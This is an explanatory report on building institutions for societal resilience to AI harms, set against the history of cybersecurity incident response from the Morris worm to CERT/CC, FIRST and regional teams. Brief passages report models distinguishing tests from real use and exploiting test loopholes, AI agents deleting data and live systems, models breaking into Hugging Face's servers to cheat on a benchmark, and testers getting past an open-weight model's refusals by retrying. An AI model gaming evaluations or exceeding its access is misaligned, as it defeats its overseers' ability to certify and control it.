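# Institutions and Professions for Defending Society Against AI Harms

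## What it means to defend society against AI harms

Defending society against AI harms means preparing hospitals, banks, governments and ordinary people for AI systems that fail or are misused. In *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), OpenAI argued that this work needs its own field, and took cybersecurity as the precedent. People protected the early internet by building a field rather than relying on a single policy or company, OpenAI wrote. That field combined software, encryption protocols (agreed methods of scrambling data so that only the intended recipient can read it), standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams.

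OpenAI claims that cybersecurity reduced the risk of going online "to a level society could live with", without eliminating it, and that people came to trust digital systems enough to run their lives and economies on them. It concluded that AI will need something similar, which national governments could encourage through industrial policy. The company gave no figures for how far the risk fell, and how well the comparison with AI holds is a separate question.

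In the same document, OpenAI argued that most developers, and almost all uses of the AI available at the time, should face minimal additional regulation. A sceptic could read the two requests together as a company asking everybody else to cope with its products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly answered that worry five months later in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which made resilience one of five principles and said that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. For instance, a very capable model might help someone create a new pathogen, and society as a whole has to provide the defence against that. He added that this is not OpenAI's only safety strategy and that the company still has to make safe systems.

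### What resilience means

OpenAI said it wanted an "AI resilience ecosystem" but did not define resilience. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave a definition in February 2026. It defines resilience as how well the systems a society runs on can resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms from general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. AI resilience in this sense is a property of a society, not the reliability of a company's software.

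Suppose that criminals use AI to attack a hospital's computers. The hospital resists the attack if staff need a second proof of identity to log in, so that a stolen password is not enough. It absorbs the attack if it can cut off the infected machines while backup systems keep critical work going. It recovers by restoring its records from offline copies, without paying a ransom. It adapts if it reports the attack to a qualified body, so that other hospitals can fix the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues list all these measures for cyberattacks, and none requires changing the AI model that the criminals used.

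Making one hospital resilient is not enough to make a society resilient, because organisations depend on each other. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in New York in 2012. The airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work, so flights kept running late.

Nobody really knows yet how much of this works against AI harms. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is still at an early stage. Their examples of resilience measures come from older risks that did not involve AI, and they found little concrete evidence on how well most of the measures carry over to AI harms.

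The case for trying to defend society has nonetheless gained support. In 2025 a group of researchers, companies and government institutes meeting in Singapore agreed on three areas of AI safety research: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the group's updated agenda, added societal resilience as a fourth area, arguing that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown prevention to be insufficient. It also said that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which supports making developers use those methods at least as much as it supports resilience.

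### Changing the technology or adapting to it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps and identifies where people can intervene. First, somebody develops a capability, which then diffuses to various users. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. That use does an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact, such as deaths or economic loss.

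A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests or release it in stages. Such measures, which Bernardi and colleagues call capability-modifying, change which capabilities exist and who has them. Adaptation reduces the harm from a capability without changing the capability or its spread. It can do this through avoidance (making the dangerous use less likely), defence (making the use less likely to succeed) or remedy (limiting the damage once it has succeeded).

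Their running example is spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker sends a message designed to win a particular person's trust. In it, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages automatically and sends them to an arms manufacturer's staff to try to gain access to the company's files.

To avoid the attack, the company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find. The state can help by threatening punishment. Although a court punishes after the crime, the threat has to deter attackers beforehand, so Bernardi and colleagues count the threat as avoidance.

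Defending against these messages means assuming they will be sent anyway. The company can install tools that warn of suspicious emails and train its employees to recognise them. It can also restrict the most sensitive files to a handful of people, who need approval from other employees to open them.

Now suppose that an employee falls for it and the criminal sells the stolen files to a foreign state. The company can still limit the damage if it has already put false documents on its servers alongside the real ones. Governments can make it less attractive for staff to go and work for the foreign state, since a design is often of little use without the people who know what was never written down. Much of the work that limits harm after an attack, such as planting false documents, has to be done before it.

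Bernardi and colleagues think that stopping dangerous AI capabilities at the source gets harder every year, because the price of any given capability keeps falling. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020; two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. Small teams can also cheaply remove the safeguards from a model if they can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Limits on who can download the weights can fail too. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request. A blunt restriction, such as making a model refuse to discuss virology, may hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists.

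Climate policy went through a similar argument. Cutting emissions is like changing AI technology, and building for a warmer world is like adapting society to it. Few people think either climate measure replaces the other, and Bernardi and colleagues likewise offer adaptation to AI as a complement to changing the technology.

Adaptation needs time above all, and there may not be much of it. Casper and Mindermann estimate that models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, which is roughly the head start defenders get. They also report that new models have raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. If defenders find a vulnerability first, they can repair it before attackers exploit it. Some developers try to use the head start by giving defenders early access. In May 2026, for example,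 OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would expand access to GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, for vetted developers and US government partners working on biological defence.

The avoid, defend and remedy scheme is a tool for thinking up measures, and Bernardi and colleagues say they do not judge the merits of the ones they list. The scheme fits crime and attacks on infrastructure well, but it fits less well when they apply it to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more high-stakes decisions to AI. The remedy they list is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from their roles, much as competition authorities undo corporate decisions that hurt consumers. That can work only while the agencies still have the power to do it, and in the worst version of this scenario people have already lost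 that power.

### The harms in view

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both systems that get their task wrong and systems that do something nobody asked of them. These are different enough that it is more useful here to separate them, which gives four kinds of harm.

Deliberate misuse is the most familiar kind of AI harm. Casper and Mindermann report steep growth in cyberattacks and in "nudification", which means using AI to turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes.

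The clearest examples in these sources of AI systems acting outside their instructions come from testing. Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. This matters for anyone who hopes to certify AI systems, because a model could pass a test and then behave differently in real use.

AI accidents are now common enough to count. AI agents, which take actions on a computer rather than only answering questions, have deleted data and live systems, according to TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk*, an opinion article from September 2026. The agents held valid credentials, so ordinary monitoring did not detect anything unusual until the damage was done. The article cites a StackGen analysis of nearly 178,000 public technology incidents, in which AI-related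 ones made up more than a tenth of reported outages, about six times the rate of 2023. The article's author is an executive at a firm that sells risk-management products, and the share would rise anyway as more companies run AI. Outsiders also cannot always tell an accident from a system exceeding its instructions, so someone has to investigate whether the agent misread the command or ignored it.

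Slow social effects are the hardest to illustrate because they seldom happen on a particular day. They include changes in the labour market, people's growing reliance on AI for their decisions, and dependence on a few suppliers. The last became visible in 2026, when organisations lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A director at the software-support firm Origina wrote in TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* that many of these organisations discovered only then that one outside decision could remove something their business relied on.

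### The OpenAI Foundation's programme

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has turned the idea into a grant programme. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, left frontier research in March 2026 to run it, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s quiet co-founder steps out*. He explained the reasoning in a June essay, *Resilience in the age of AI*.

Zaremba uses fire and electricity as precedents, rather than cybersecurity. Fire kept people warm but also burned down their cities, until societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. Edison's Pearl Street Station brought electricity to Manhattan in 1882, and electrocutions and public panic followed. Some cities debated giving electricity up. Insulated wires, breakers, independent testing by Underwriters Laboratories and a shared National Electrical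 Code together made it safe. Zaremba argues that societies have only years to make AI safe, whereas fire took millennia and electricity took decades.

The programme starts with four areas:

- defence against engineered pandemics, with a preference for measures that work whatever the pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning;
- the security of critical computer systems, especially for organisations that society depends on and that have little money for defence;
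- the safety of AI models themselves, including independent institutions to evaluate them;
- the effects of AI on young people, beginning with independent research.

The OpenAI Foundation took a while to settle on the list. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (March 2026) mentioned model safety, young users and biological threats but not cybersecurity. The Foundation treats jobs and the economy as part of the resilience agenda but runs its work on them as a separate programme.

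Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome depended primarily on technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He now considers it "only one part of the puzzle", but still includes it in resilience, as the third of his areas. His usage differs from that of the researchers. Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as a further layer around the technical safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues class training a model to behave as capability modification, which adaptation is supposed to complement. The electricity story also includes both kinds of protection, since insulation makes the wiring itself safer and a fire department helps when the wiring has failed.

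### Competing uses of the term

The word has spread well beyond these circles. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026), an article in the trade publication IT Pro, reported that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. The more than 50 experts who gave Woollaston their views did not entirely agree on what it means. To a backup team, it means restoring a system after an AI agent has corrupted or deleted something. Security teams think of agents as a new kind of identity to manage, and people in governance want proof to show regulators.

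Sellers define resilience in their own ways. Veeam, which sells backup and recovery software, builds its "AI resilience strategy" on recovery testing and data governance, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI resilience strategy drives Veeam's recovery focus* (2026). The Origina director who wrote about Anthropic's models uses the word to mean continuing to do business when an AI service disappears, for whatever reason.

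These are all sensible goals, but a company can achieve every one of them while society stays as exposed as before. The confusion also affects how funding is reported. Woollaston writes that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, whereas Zaremba gives that figure for resilience and disease research together.

### The bodies and the tasks

In this report, "developer" means whoever trains an AI model, and "deployer" means whoever puts an AI system to use, such as a hospital or a bank. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models.

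The work itself comes down to eight tasks:

1. Find the institutions most exposed to AI harms and strengthen them before anything happens.
2. Disclose flaws and pass on warnings. A flaw is a weakness in an AI system that could lead to harm, whether or not it has done so. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells those who can fix it before telling the public, under agreed deadlines. An information sharing centre is a membership body through which organisations in one sector exchange warnings.
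3. Report and investigate incidents, the events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or unauthorised action. Near misses belong here too: events that could have become incidents, but that somebody stopped or that came to nothing.
4. Respond to emergencies. Cybersecurity has long relied on incident response teams, standing groups that receive reports of security events, coordinate the response and issue warnings. People often call them CERTs or CSIRTs.
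5. Set standards and audit developers. In an audit, an outside party checks whether an organisation meets stated requirements, whereas an evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do.
6. Insure the risks. Insurance spreads the cost of an accident, and Bengio and colleagues include it among their measures because it can also reward long-term investment in safety.
7. Train the people who will do all this, and give employers some way of telling who is competent. Certification attests that a person or product meets a standard, and accreditation that an organisation is competent to do a kind of work. Licensing goes further and makes permission a legal condition of doing it.
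8. Settle who builds the institutions and who pays for them. The benefits of resilience spread so widely, as Bengio and colleagues point out, that each organisation tends to spend too little on it.

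## How cybersecurity became a profession

Computer security, which OpenAI now cites as a precedent, barely existed as a field when Dorothy Denning began studying it as a doctoral student at Purdue University in late 1972. Denning (2003), in *Cyber Security as an Emergent Infrastructure*, recalled that few academics worked on it and that it had no conferences, journals or professional societies of its own. Researchers presented security papers at conferences on more established subjects, such as operating systems.

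Sixteen years later, the US National Security Agency had a National Computer Security Center, but the agency was responsible for classified information. The internet was an unclassified network for researchers, and nobody was responsible for the security of all of it.

The people who filled that gap were mostly not the researchers who had designed the internet or studied its security. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) reconstructs what they did from documents and interviews with 17 early leaders, so this history relies partly on the memories of people who built the institutions. Their work, incident response, is only one branch of cybersecurity. Others include a shared list of known flaws (the CVE list), information sharing centres, product security evaluation, certification of individuals and cyber insurance. But incident response has an unusually clear starting point.

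### The worm of November 1988

On 2 November 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. According to Slayton and Clarke, he had intended a harmless experiment. The internet linked more than 60,000 computers at the time. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, whose auditors work for the US Congress, describes how the worm got into computers on the network.

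The worm could enter a computer through sendmail, the program that delivered email, because a testing feature let a stranger send it a program to run. It could also enter through an error in fingerd, which looked up details about users. The worm guessed passwords too. In an earlier study, researchers had guessed up to 30% of passwords just by trying the account name and a couple of variations. Many computers also let users of certain "trusted" machines log in without a password, so the worm could spread from one infected computer to its neighbours. Copies of the worm piled up on a machine until it could do little other work.

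The worm destroyed no files and exposed no private mail. No one was responsible for counting the infected computers, so only rough estimates exist. Newspapers reported 6,000, but that figure apparently came from taking an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected and applying it to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked around online thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million.

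Programmers at Berkeley had a fix for sendmail by Thursday morning, the day after the outbreak, and one for fingerd by that night. Distributing the fixes was harder. Many sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the fixes. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, according to the chronology in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting instructions and had no expert on site to choose between them. Slayton and Clarke describe programmers wondering whether the software they had received was a patch or another virus, and whether they were really talking to MIT.

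They recovered from the attack largely because many of them knew each other. Officials and researchers who met on 8 November to review the attack credited the "old boy network" of computer scientists, rather than government staff, with analysing and removing the worm. Much later, Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, credited two scientists at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the internet's sponsor, with leading the response. But one of them, William Scherlis, told the magazine that the universities analysed the worm while he and his colleague helped to check the fixes and pass them on.

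### The CERT Coordination Center

The people at the 8 November meeting did not want to rely on personal contacts again. They recommended a centre where computer managers could report problems and get solutions, backed by a team of specialists who could mobilise quickly. They also wanted a bank of telephone lines that would play recorded bulletins if the network went down. Meanwhile, Scherlis and his colleague Stephen Squires proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team" to the head of DARPA.

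The team was based in Pittsburgh partly by chance. On 14 November, DARPA's deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to start the team there, according to Claims Journal (2015). DARPA funded it, and Richard Pethia, the first director, remembered the arrangement as a handshake agreement. The Defense Department announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on 6 December, and its Coordination Center, CERT/CC, took its first call that night. By the end of the first week, Pethia had found four people to work on it part-time.

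Some of the original staff had no experience in computer security. Mark Zajicek had a degree in electrical engineering and bioengineering and was already working for Pethia. He answered the phone, wrote down the problem and passed it to someone at the institute who knew the technology. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, heard how this worked, decided she could do it too, and later became a leader in helping other teams get started.

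The centre was designed to rely on outside experts. When announcing it, DARPA (1988) argued that the internet contained too many kinds of computer and software for one organisation to keep all the necessary expertise in-house, so the centre would coordinate experts who worked elsewhere. DeHart (1989) told internet users that its mission was to supplement the way informally organised experts already dealt with emergencies. GAO reported that by June 1989 the centre had five people and could call on more than 100 specialists.

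CERT/CC could recommend that a university or other organization install a fix, but it had no authority to require it, so it had to earn enough credibility for people to follow its advice. GAO thought the internet needed more than an advisory body and recommended that a group of government agencies set security policy for the whole network.

CERT/CC also took on the job of dealing with flaws in software, and went on to build secure channels to about 800 software developers. One software company told GAO that it had to produce about a dozen versions of each fix for its different products, and that sending a fix to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. A published fix helped only those who installed it. Berkeley sent out a repair for a file-transfer program in October 1988, but in the next two months intruders used the flaw to enter several sites. One was the research organisation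 Mitre, whose staff had repaired many of their computers but not the one the intruders found.

*Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) analysed 4,299 incidents from the records of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) for 1989 to 1995. In 1999 alone, CERT/CC received more than 9,000 reports, according to AFCEA. CERT/CC attributed the growth in reports in its early years to more computers on the internet, more intruders, and more people knowing that the centre existed. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much more dangerous the internet had become.

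DARPA expected to fund CERT/CC for perhaps three to five years, until internet users saw its value and someone else took over the funding. CERT/CC had about 70 full-time experts by 2000 and later grew to 250 people with a budget of $70 million, but Communications of the ACM reported that the US government still provided most of the money.

### FIRST

DARPA intended CERT/CC as a prototype for teams serving other networks, and US agencies soon copied it. The Department of Energy began setting up its own centre in February 1989, and NASA and the military also formed teams.

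Once several teams were at work, they needed someone to connect them. Later in 1989, a worm called Worms Against Nuclear Killers spread around the world on DECnet, a network with its own technical rules. Scientists at different sites analysed it separately, and because of small errors in their work, they didn't realise they were all looking at the same worm. Responders later said they could have acted faster if they had been able to share information with people they trusted.

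In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams set up the "CERT System". Nine of the eleven members were US government agencies, and the only foreign one was the French part of a space physics network. The name made the group sound like a branch of CERT/CC, so in 1992 it became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST.

FIRST was more like a club of teams than an emergency service. To join, a team needed a nomination from an existing member and the approval of two-thirds of the steering committee. It also had to explain whom it served, how to reach it and how it kept its communications secure. Slayton and Clarke regard these requirements as the first step towards accrediting response teams. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which FIRST listed as the home of its secretariat, announced the forum publicly in March 1993. By then FIRST had 21 teams, 16 from the United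 States and five from Europe.

CERT/CC had a practical reason to help foreign teams, because attacks on American computers often started abroad. When two hackers in Denmark tried to break into NASA's computers, CERT/CC and the Danish police helped the local computing centre catch them. The Danish research network formed its own team in the summer of 1991.

### AusCERT

Australia's first team grew out of similar attacks, but it had to start without government money. In 1992 intruders used computers at three universities in Brisbane to attack government sites in the United States and Europe. NASA subsidised Australia's connection to the internet, so the universities feared losing a lot of research funding if the attacks continued. The universities caught the intruders by working together and concluded that Australia needed a response team in its own time zone.

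According to AusCERT's *Forming an Incident Response Team* (1995), the universities asked the federal government to fund an incident response team, but it refused in late 1992. They decided to pay for the team themselves. Staff spent February finding secure premises and writing crude software to track incidents, and the team opened on 8 March 1993 as the Security Emergency Response Team. CERT/CC gave a great deal of advice by email and in a conference call. The two teams also had to agree on how to write dates, because 1/8/94 means 1 August in Australia and 8 January in the United States.

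At first the team "had no authority to act, it just existed". Persuading universities that they needed it took a long time, and it gained real acceptance only when most directors of university computing centres agreed to contribute money. From 1 April 1994, a contract with the Australian academic network gave the team, by then called AusCERT, formal authority to act on the network's behalf.

AusCERT also wrote down what it had learned about running a team. One full-time technician could comfortably handle one new incident a day with 20 older ones still open. Round-the-clock cover needed at least three full-time staff, because people who were always on call burned out. AusCERT advised new teams to ask each organisation's chief executive to name a security contact, since the technician who ran the network might lack the authority to make decisions in an emergency. These rules came from one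 small team's experience, but they are more specific than anything in the plans for CERT/CC.

Smith and Ingram argue that the Australian government spent too little on civilian cybersecurity organisations and relied too heavily on the military and intelligence agencies. Graham Ingram managed AusCERT from 2002 to 2014, so he is not a neutral judge. But the government's own readiness team, created in 2005, reportedly consisted of one technician and one policy adviser.

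### When personal trust stopped working

Responders need to trust each other because they share information that could help attackers if it leaked, such as a draft warning about a flaw that has no fix yet. In the early years, most responders could rely on people they had met, or on someone they trusted to vouch for a newcomer.

By September 1996 FIRST had 59 member teams, of which 23 were commercial, more than came from either civilian government or universities. A task force FIRST set up that year worried that companies might not cooperate, because they competed with each other and had promised their customers confidentiality. Slayton and Clarke find that this fear faded over time, partly because people moved freely between universities, government and business. But the task force also correctly predicted that maintaining trust would be a major challenge as FIRST opened up.

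The responders first tried to write down how a team should behave. In June 1998 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published its expectations for response teams. The group expected every team to state publicly whom it served, what authority it had, which incidents it handled and how others could communicate with it securely. CERT/CC published a handbook for new teams that December. Moira West-Brown of CERT/CC helped write it, as did two Europeans, Klaus-Peter Kossakowski and Don Stikvoort, who had helped found the German and Dutch academic teams.

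The handbook described technical experience as desirable in new hires, but it gave far more weight to a person's "willingness and ability to follow procedures" and to deal professionally with others. Slayton and Clarke see this as typical of the work, much of which consisted of following protocols and encouraging good practice rather than discovering anything new.

Hiring on this basis makes sense, because a responder who forgets to record a call or passes a confidential report to the wrong person does damage that programming skill can't undo. But the handbook gives the opinion of experienced practitioners, and Slayton and Clarke do not test whether teams that hired this way performed better. Incident response also needed some people with rare technical skills. Reviewers of the 1988 worm had stressed that very few people could take such a program apart quickly. CERT/CC could have a bioengineering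 graduate answer the phones because it had specialists to pass the problem to.

Teams had agreed on what good behaviour was, but no one could tell from this which teams would behave well, and coordination was still slow. When the Melissa virus spread in March 1999, FIRST asked its members how they had been affected, and producing a global summary took almost four days. Kossakowski remembers that "most of the global map was blank," although CERT/CC received calls from as far away as Qatar and New Zealand.

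### Accreditation in Europe

European teams had already tried a central solution. From 1997, the European association of research networks funded a pilot project called EuroCERT to pass reports between countries and keep an overview of incidents across Europe. Some teams thought it was too top-down and felt it competed with them. Others could not agree whether it should only forward messages or handle incidents itself. It closed in September 1999 after its main operator took a job at the technology company Cisco.

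About a week later, several teams met in Amsterdam and decided against a permanent centre because their needs differed too much. They still wanted a way to decide whom to trust, so Kossakowski and Stikvoort designed the Trusted Introducer service, which opened in September 2000. The service "listed" a team once satisfied that it was genuine. To grant the higher status of "accredited", it checked whether the team complied with best practice and charged an initial fee and an annual fee. It had 55 listed teams and 8 accredited ones at the end of 2001, and 92 listed and 48 accredited by 2006.

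Kossakowski and Stikvoort had helped write the guidelines, used them to draw up the accreditation criteria, and then won the contract to run the service with the only bid. The research association kept some control through a review board and by reopening the contract from time to time, but the two men's companies won it every time and were still running the service in 2020. Slayton and Clarke attribute this to the community's trust in them, which means that the system for replacing personal trust depended on trust in two people. Stikvoort himself considered accreditation a condition for building trust, which people still had to do individually.

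### What became global and what stayed regional

Response teams everywhere adopted encryption. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) is a program that encrypts messages and lets the reader check who sent them. By 1998 FIRST required every applicant to supply a PGP key, the code others need to send the applicant a secure message. Two teams that had never met could now at least be sure that a message was authentic, which programmers could not do in 1988. Security warnings and software patches also circulated worldwide.

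A shared format for incident reports did less well. Each team described incidents in its own way, so different teams could report the same problem without realising it. In 2000 European responders began work on IODEF, a format that computers could process automatically. Andrew Cormack, who ran the British academic team, wanted to keep the project small at first, but the number of contributors and the list of features both grew. The format became an official internet standard in December 2007, but teams had to agree on how to fill it in before it was useful. China and Japan also added extensions for their own languages. Most exchange of incident data remained slow and depended on existing trust between partners.

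Training also stayed partly regional. The Europeans considered CERT/CC's course materials but found them too expensive, so they wrote their own for a course called TRANSITS, which the European Commission funded from July 2002 to June 2005. It took two days instead of CERT/CC's three because many employers would not pay for the extra day. Participants soon asked for more time to get to know each other, so the organisers added a Friday night social event. Cormack estimates that at least half of Europe's incident responders have taken the course. Teams in Asia and Latin America adapted it for their own use.

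In February 2003, 15 teams in the Asia-Pacific region founded their own forum, APCERT. They looked at the European accreditation scheme, but they charged no fees because the economies they served differed widely in wealth. Any team could become a general member if nobody on the steering committee objected within seven days. Full membership required a sponsor, as it did in FIRST. APCERT also helped members during incidents, partly because they needed someone to translate between their languages. The European forum left such work to individual teams.

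Slayton and Clarke attribute the pattern to how responders built these systems, and reject the idea that maintenance work is local by nature. Responders formed their closest working relationships with nearby colleagues, whom they could meet several times a year, and got money from regional bodies with regional aims. The evidence partly supports this explanation. Japanese teams attended meetings around the world, including in Santiago and Lima, so a determined team could overcome distance. Political hostility did not rule out cooperation either. Chinese and Korean hackers often attacked Japanese systems over historical grievances, yet teams from all three countries ran a joint exercise in 2004. But if trust depends on people spending time together, as several interviewees believed, no change in funding or history would have made it easy to extend trust to hundreds of teams.

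Personal networks persisted. In *Secrecy versus Openness*, Schmidt (2014) studied the responses to the cyberattacks on Estonia and to Conficker, a malicious program that took over large numbers of computers. He concluded that the technical communities involved experimented with openness in the early years and later became much more closed, but still played a pivotal role in responding to large attacks.

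### How long it took

The emergency desk came within weeks of the worm. The arrangements that let strangers work together took between one and two decades.

| Institution | In operation | Time since the worm | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | December 1988 | 5 weeks | Experts recommended it within a week; Pethia improvised the staffing |
| FIRST, at first as the CERT System | 1990 | 1 to 2 years | DARPA foresaw several teams; the members worked out the form |
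| AusCERT, at first as SERT | March 1993 | 4 years | Universities improvised after the government refused a grant |
| Common expectations for response teams | June 1998 | nearly 10 years | Planned by a standards working group |
| Trusted Introducer | September 2000 | nearly 12 years | Planned after EuroCERT failed |
| TRANSITS training | July 2002 | nearly 14 years | Planned, with European Commission money |
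| APCERT | February 2003 | 14 years | Grew out of a regional working group from 1997 |
| IODEF as an internet standard | December 2007 | 19 years | Planned, but hard to use without further agreements |

The quickest institutions had the least planning, but this does not show that improvisation works better, because they also had an easier problem. Answering a telephone is easier than deciding which of a hundred strangers to trust, which no one had to do until the community had grown. Planning from above also sometimes worked. South Korea's government created its national team in 1996 as part of a law to promote the digital economy, while Japan's grew out of a working group of network engineers, and both became active members of the international community. EuroCERT struggled because the teams it was meant to serve had never agreed on what they wanted from it.

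These institutions did not always provide a timely warning. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus hit most US federal agencies, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) found that the government had failed to detect it early and warn them. Defense officials had first recommended a national centre with round-the-clock staff in December 1988, but the Department of Homeland Security did not set up US-CERT, a national operations team modelled on CERT/CC, until 2003.

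## What carries over from cybersecurity and what does not

The Morris worm of 1988 was in some ways an easy emergency to handle. The computers it struck had owners, who noticed because their machines slowed down so much. Programmers could then take the worm apart, find the errors it exploited and write fixes within two days. The cybersecurity institutions that grew up afterward rely on all of these conditions, and many AI harms lack at least one.

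### Finding something to fix

Ordinary software flaws still follow the pattern of 1988. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

A criminal might use a model to write a fraudulent email, a case the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The model cannot determine whether a persuasive email is for marketing or for fraud, because only the criminal's software connects the email to the rest of the attack. The developer has no faulty line of code to correct. It can train the model to refuse more requests, but the model will then refuse honest marketers too.

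Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in places such as email filters, browsers and staff training. Cybersecurity already uses all of these, so this part of the comparison holds up well. The practice of reporting a flaw to the developer and waiting for a patch carries over to AI less well.

Sometimes the developer cannot deliver a patch, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer can then no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use, and users can remove its safeguards. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

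### Noticing the harm

A cyberattack usually leaves traces on a machine whose owner has a reason to look for them, but a voter who believes a fake video has no machine to inspect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. When a defect causes a car crash, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms do.

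Fraud victims may know they lost money without knowing that AI was involved. The FBI counted AI-related scams for the first time in its report on 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). It received 22,364 complaints, with losses of almost $893 million. But the report relies entirely on what people submit, as CyberScoop notes, so the count probably misses the most convincing fakes.

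Much of cybersecurity also assumes an opponent who wants something. An AI agent that deletes a company's records by mistake does not fit that assumption. Android Authority's *OpenAI's next model just went rogue and beat a benchmark* (2026) reported another case that does not fit. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. Strong passwords and network monitoring help against any intruder, human or not. But the threat of prison does not deter a model, though it may deter a criminal or make a developer more careful.

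### Whether cybersecurity succeeded

OpenAI claims that cybersecurity cut the risk to a level society could tolerate. This is hard to test because nobody knows what the losses would have been without cybersecurity. The recent trend isn't encouraging. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center at $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597.

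Fraud, such as fake investment schemes, accounted for 85% of the money lost. Attacks on computers themselves produced far fewer complaints. Security Point Break (2026) reports just over 3,600 complaints about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. These made up 39% of the complaints that the FBI classed as cyber threats, and data breaches made up another 36%, or roughly 3,300. The whole category was about 1% of the million complaints. That share understates the damage, since one breach can expose millions of people's data. Reported ransomware losses came to only $32.3 million, but the FBI warns that victims often leave out downtime and repairs.

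Perhaps cybersecurity protected machines fairly well, so criminals turned to deceiving the people who use them. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, because fraud is much older than the internet and may simply have followed people online as more of life moved there. If the explanation is right, it is bad news for AI resilience, because AI makes persuasive messages and cloned voices easy to produce.

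Quick action after a fraud helps. In 2025, an FBI team that tries to stop stolen money before it reaches the thieves handled 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. That is a good success rate, but the $679 million was only about 3% of the year's reported losses.

Narayanan and Kapoor take a more favorable view of cybersecurity in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and a 15-year-old could once bring down a leading shopping site. Defenders coped without restricting access to computers. They paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and improved browsers and operating systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this was painful and that some systems are still poorly defended, including those of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.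 Cybersecurity seems to have worked best where a rich company maintains the product.

The record is uneven partly because buyers can't judge security. Suppose two firms sell appointment software to hospitals, and one spends an extra year on testing and charges more. A hospital can compare prices and features but can't see the testing, so it has little reason to pay the higher price. The careful firm then has to cut its testing or lose the sale. When the cheaper software fails, patients bear much of the harm, so its maker has even less reason to improve it.

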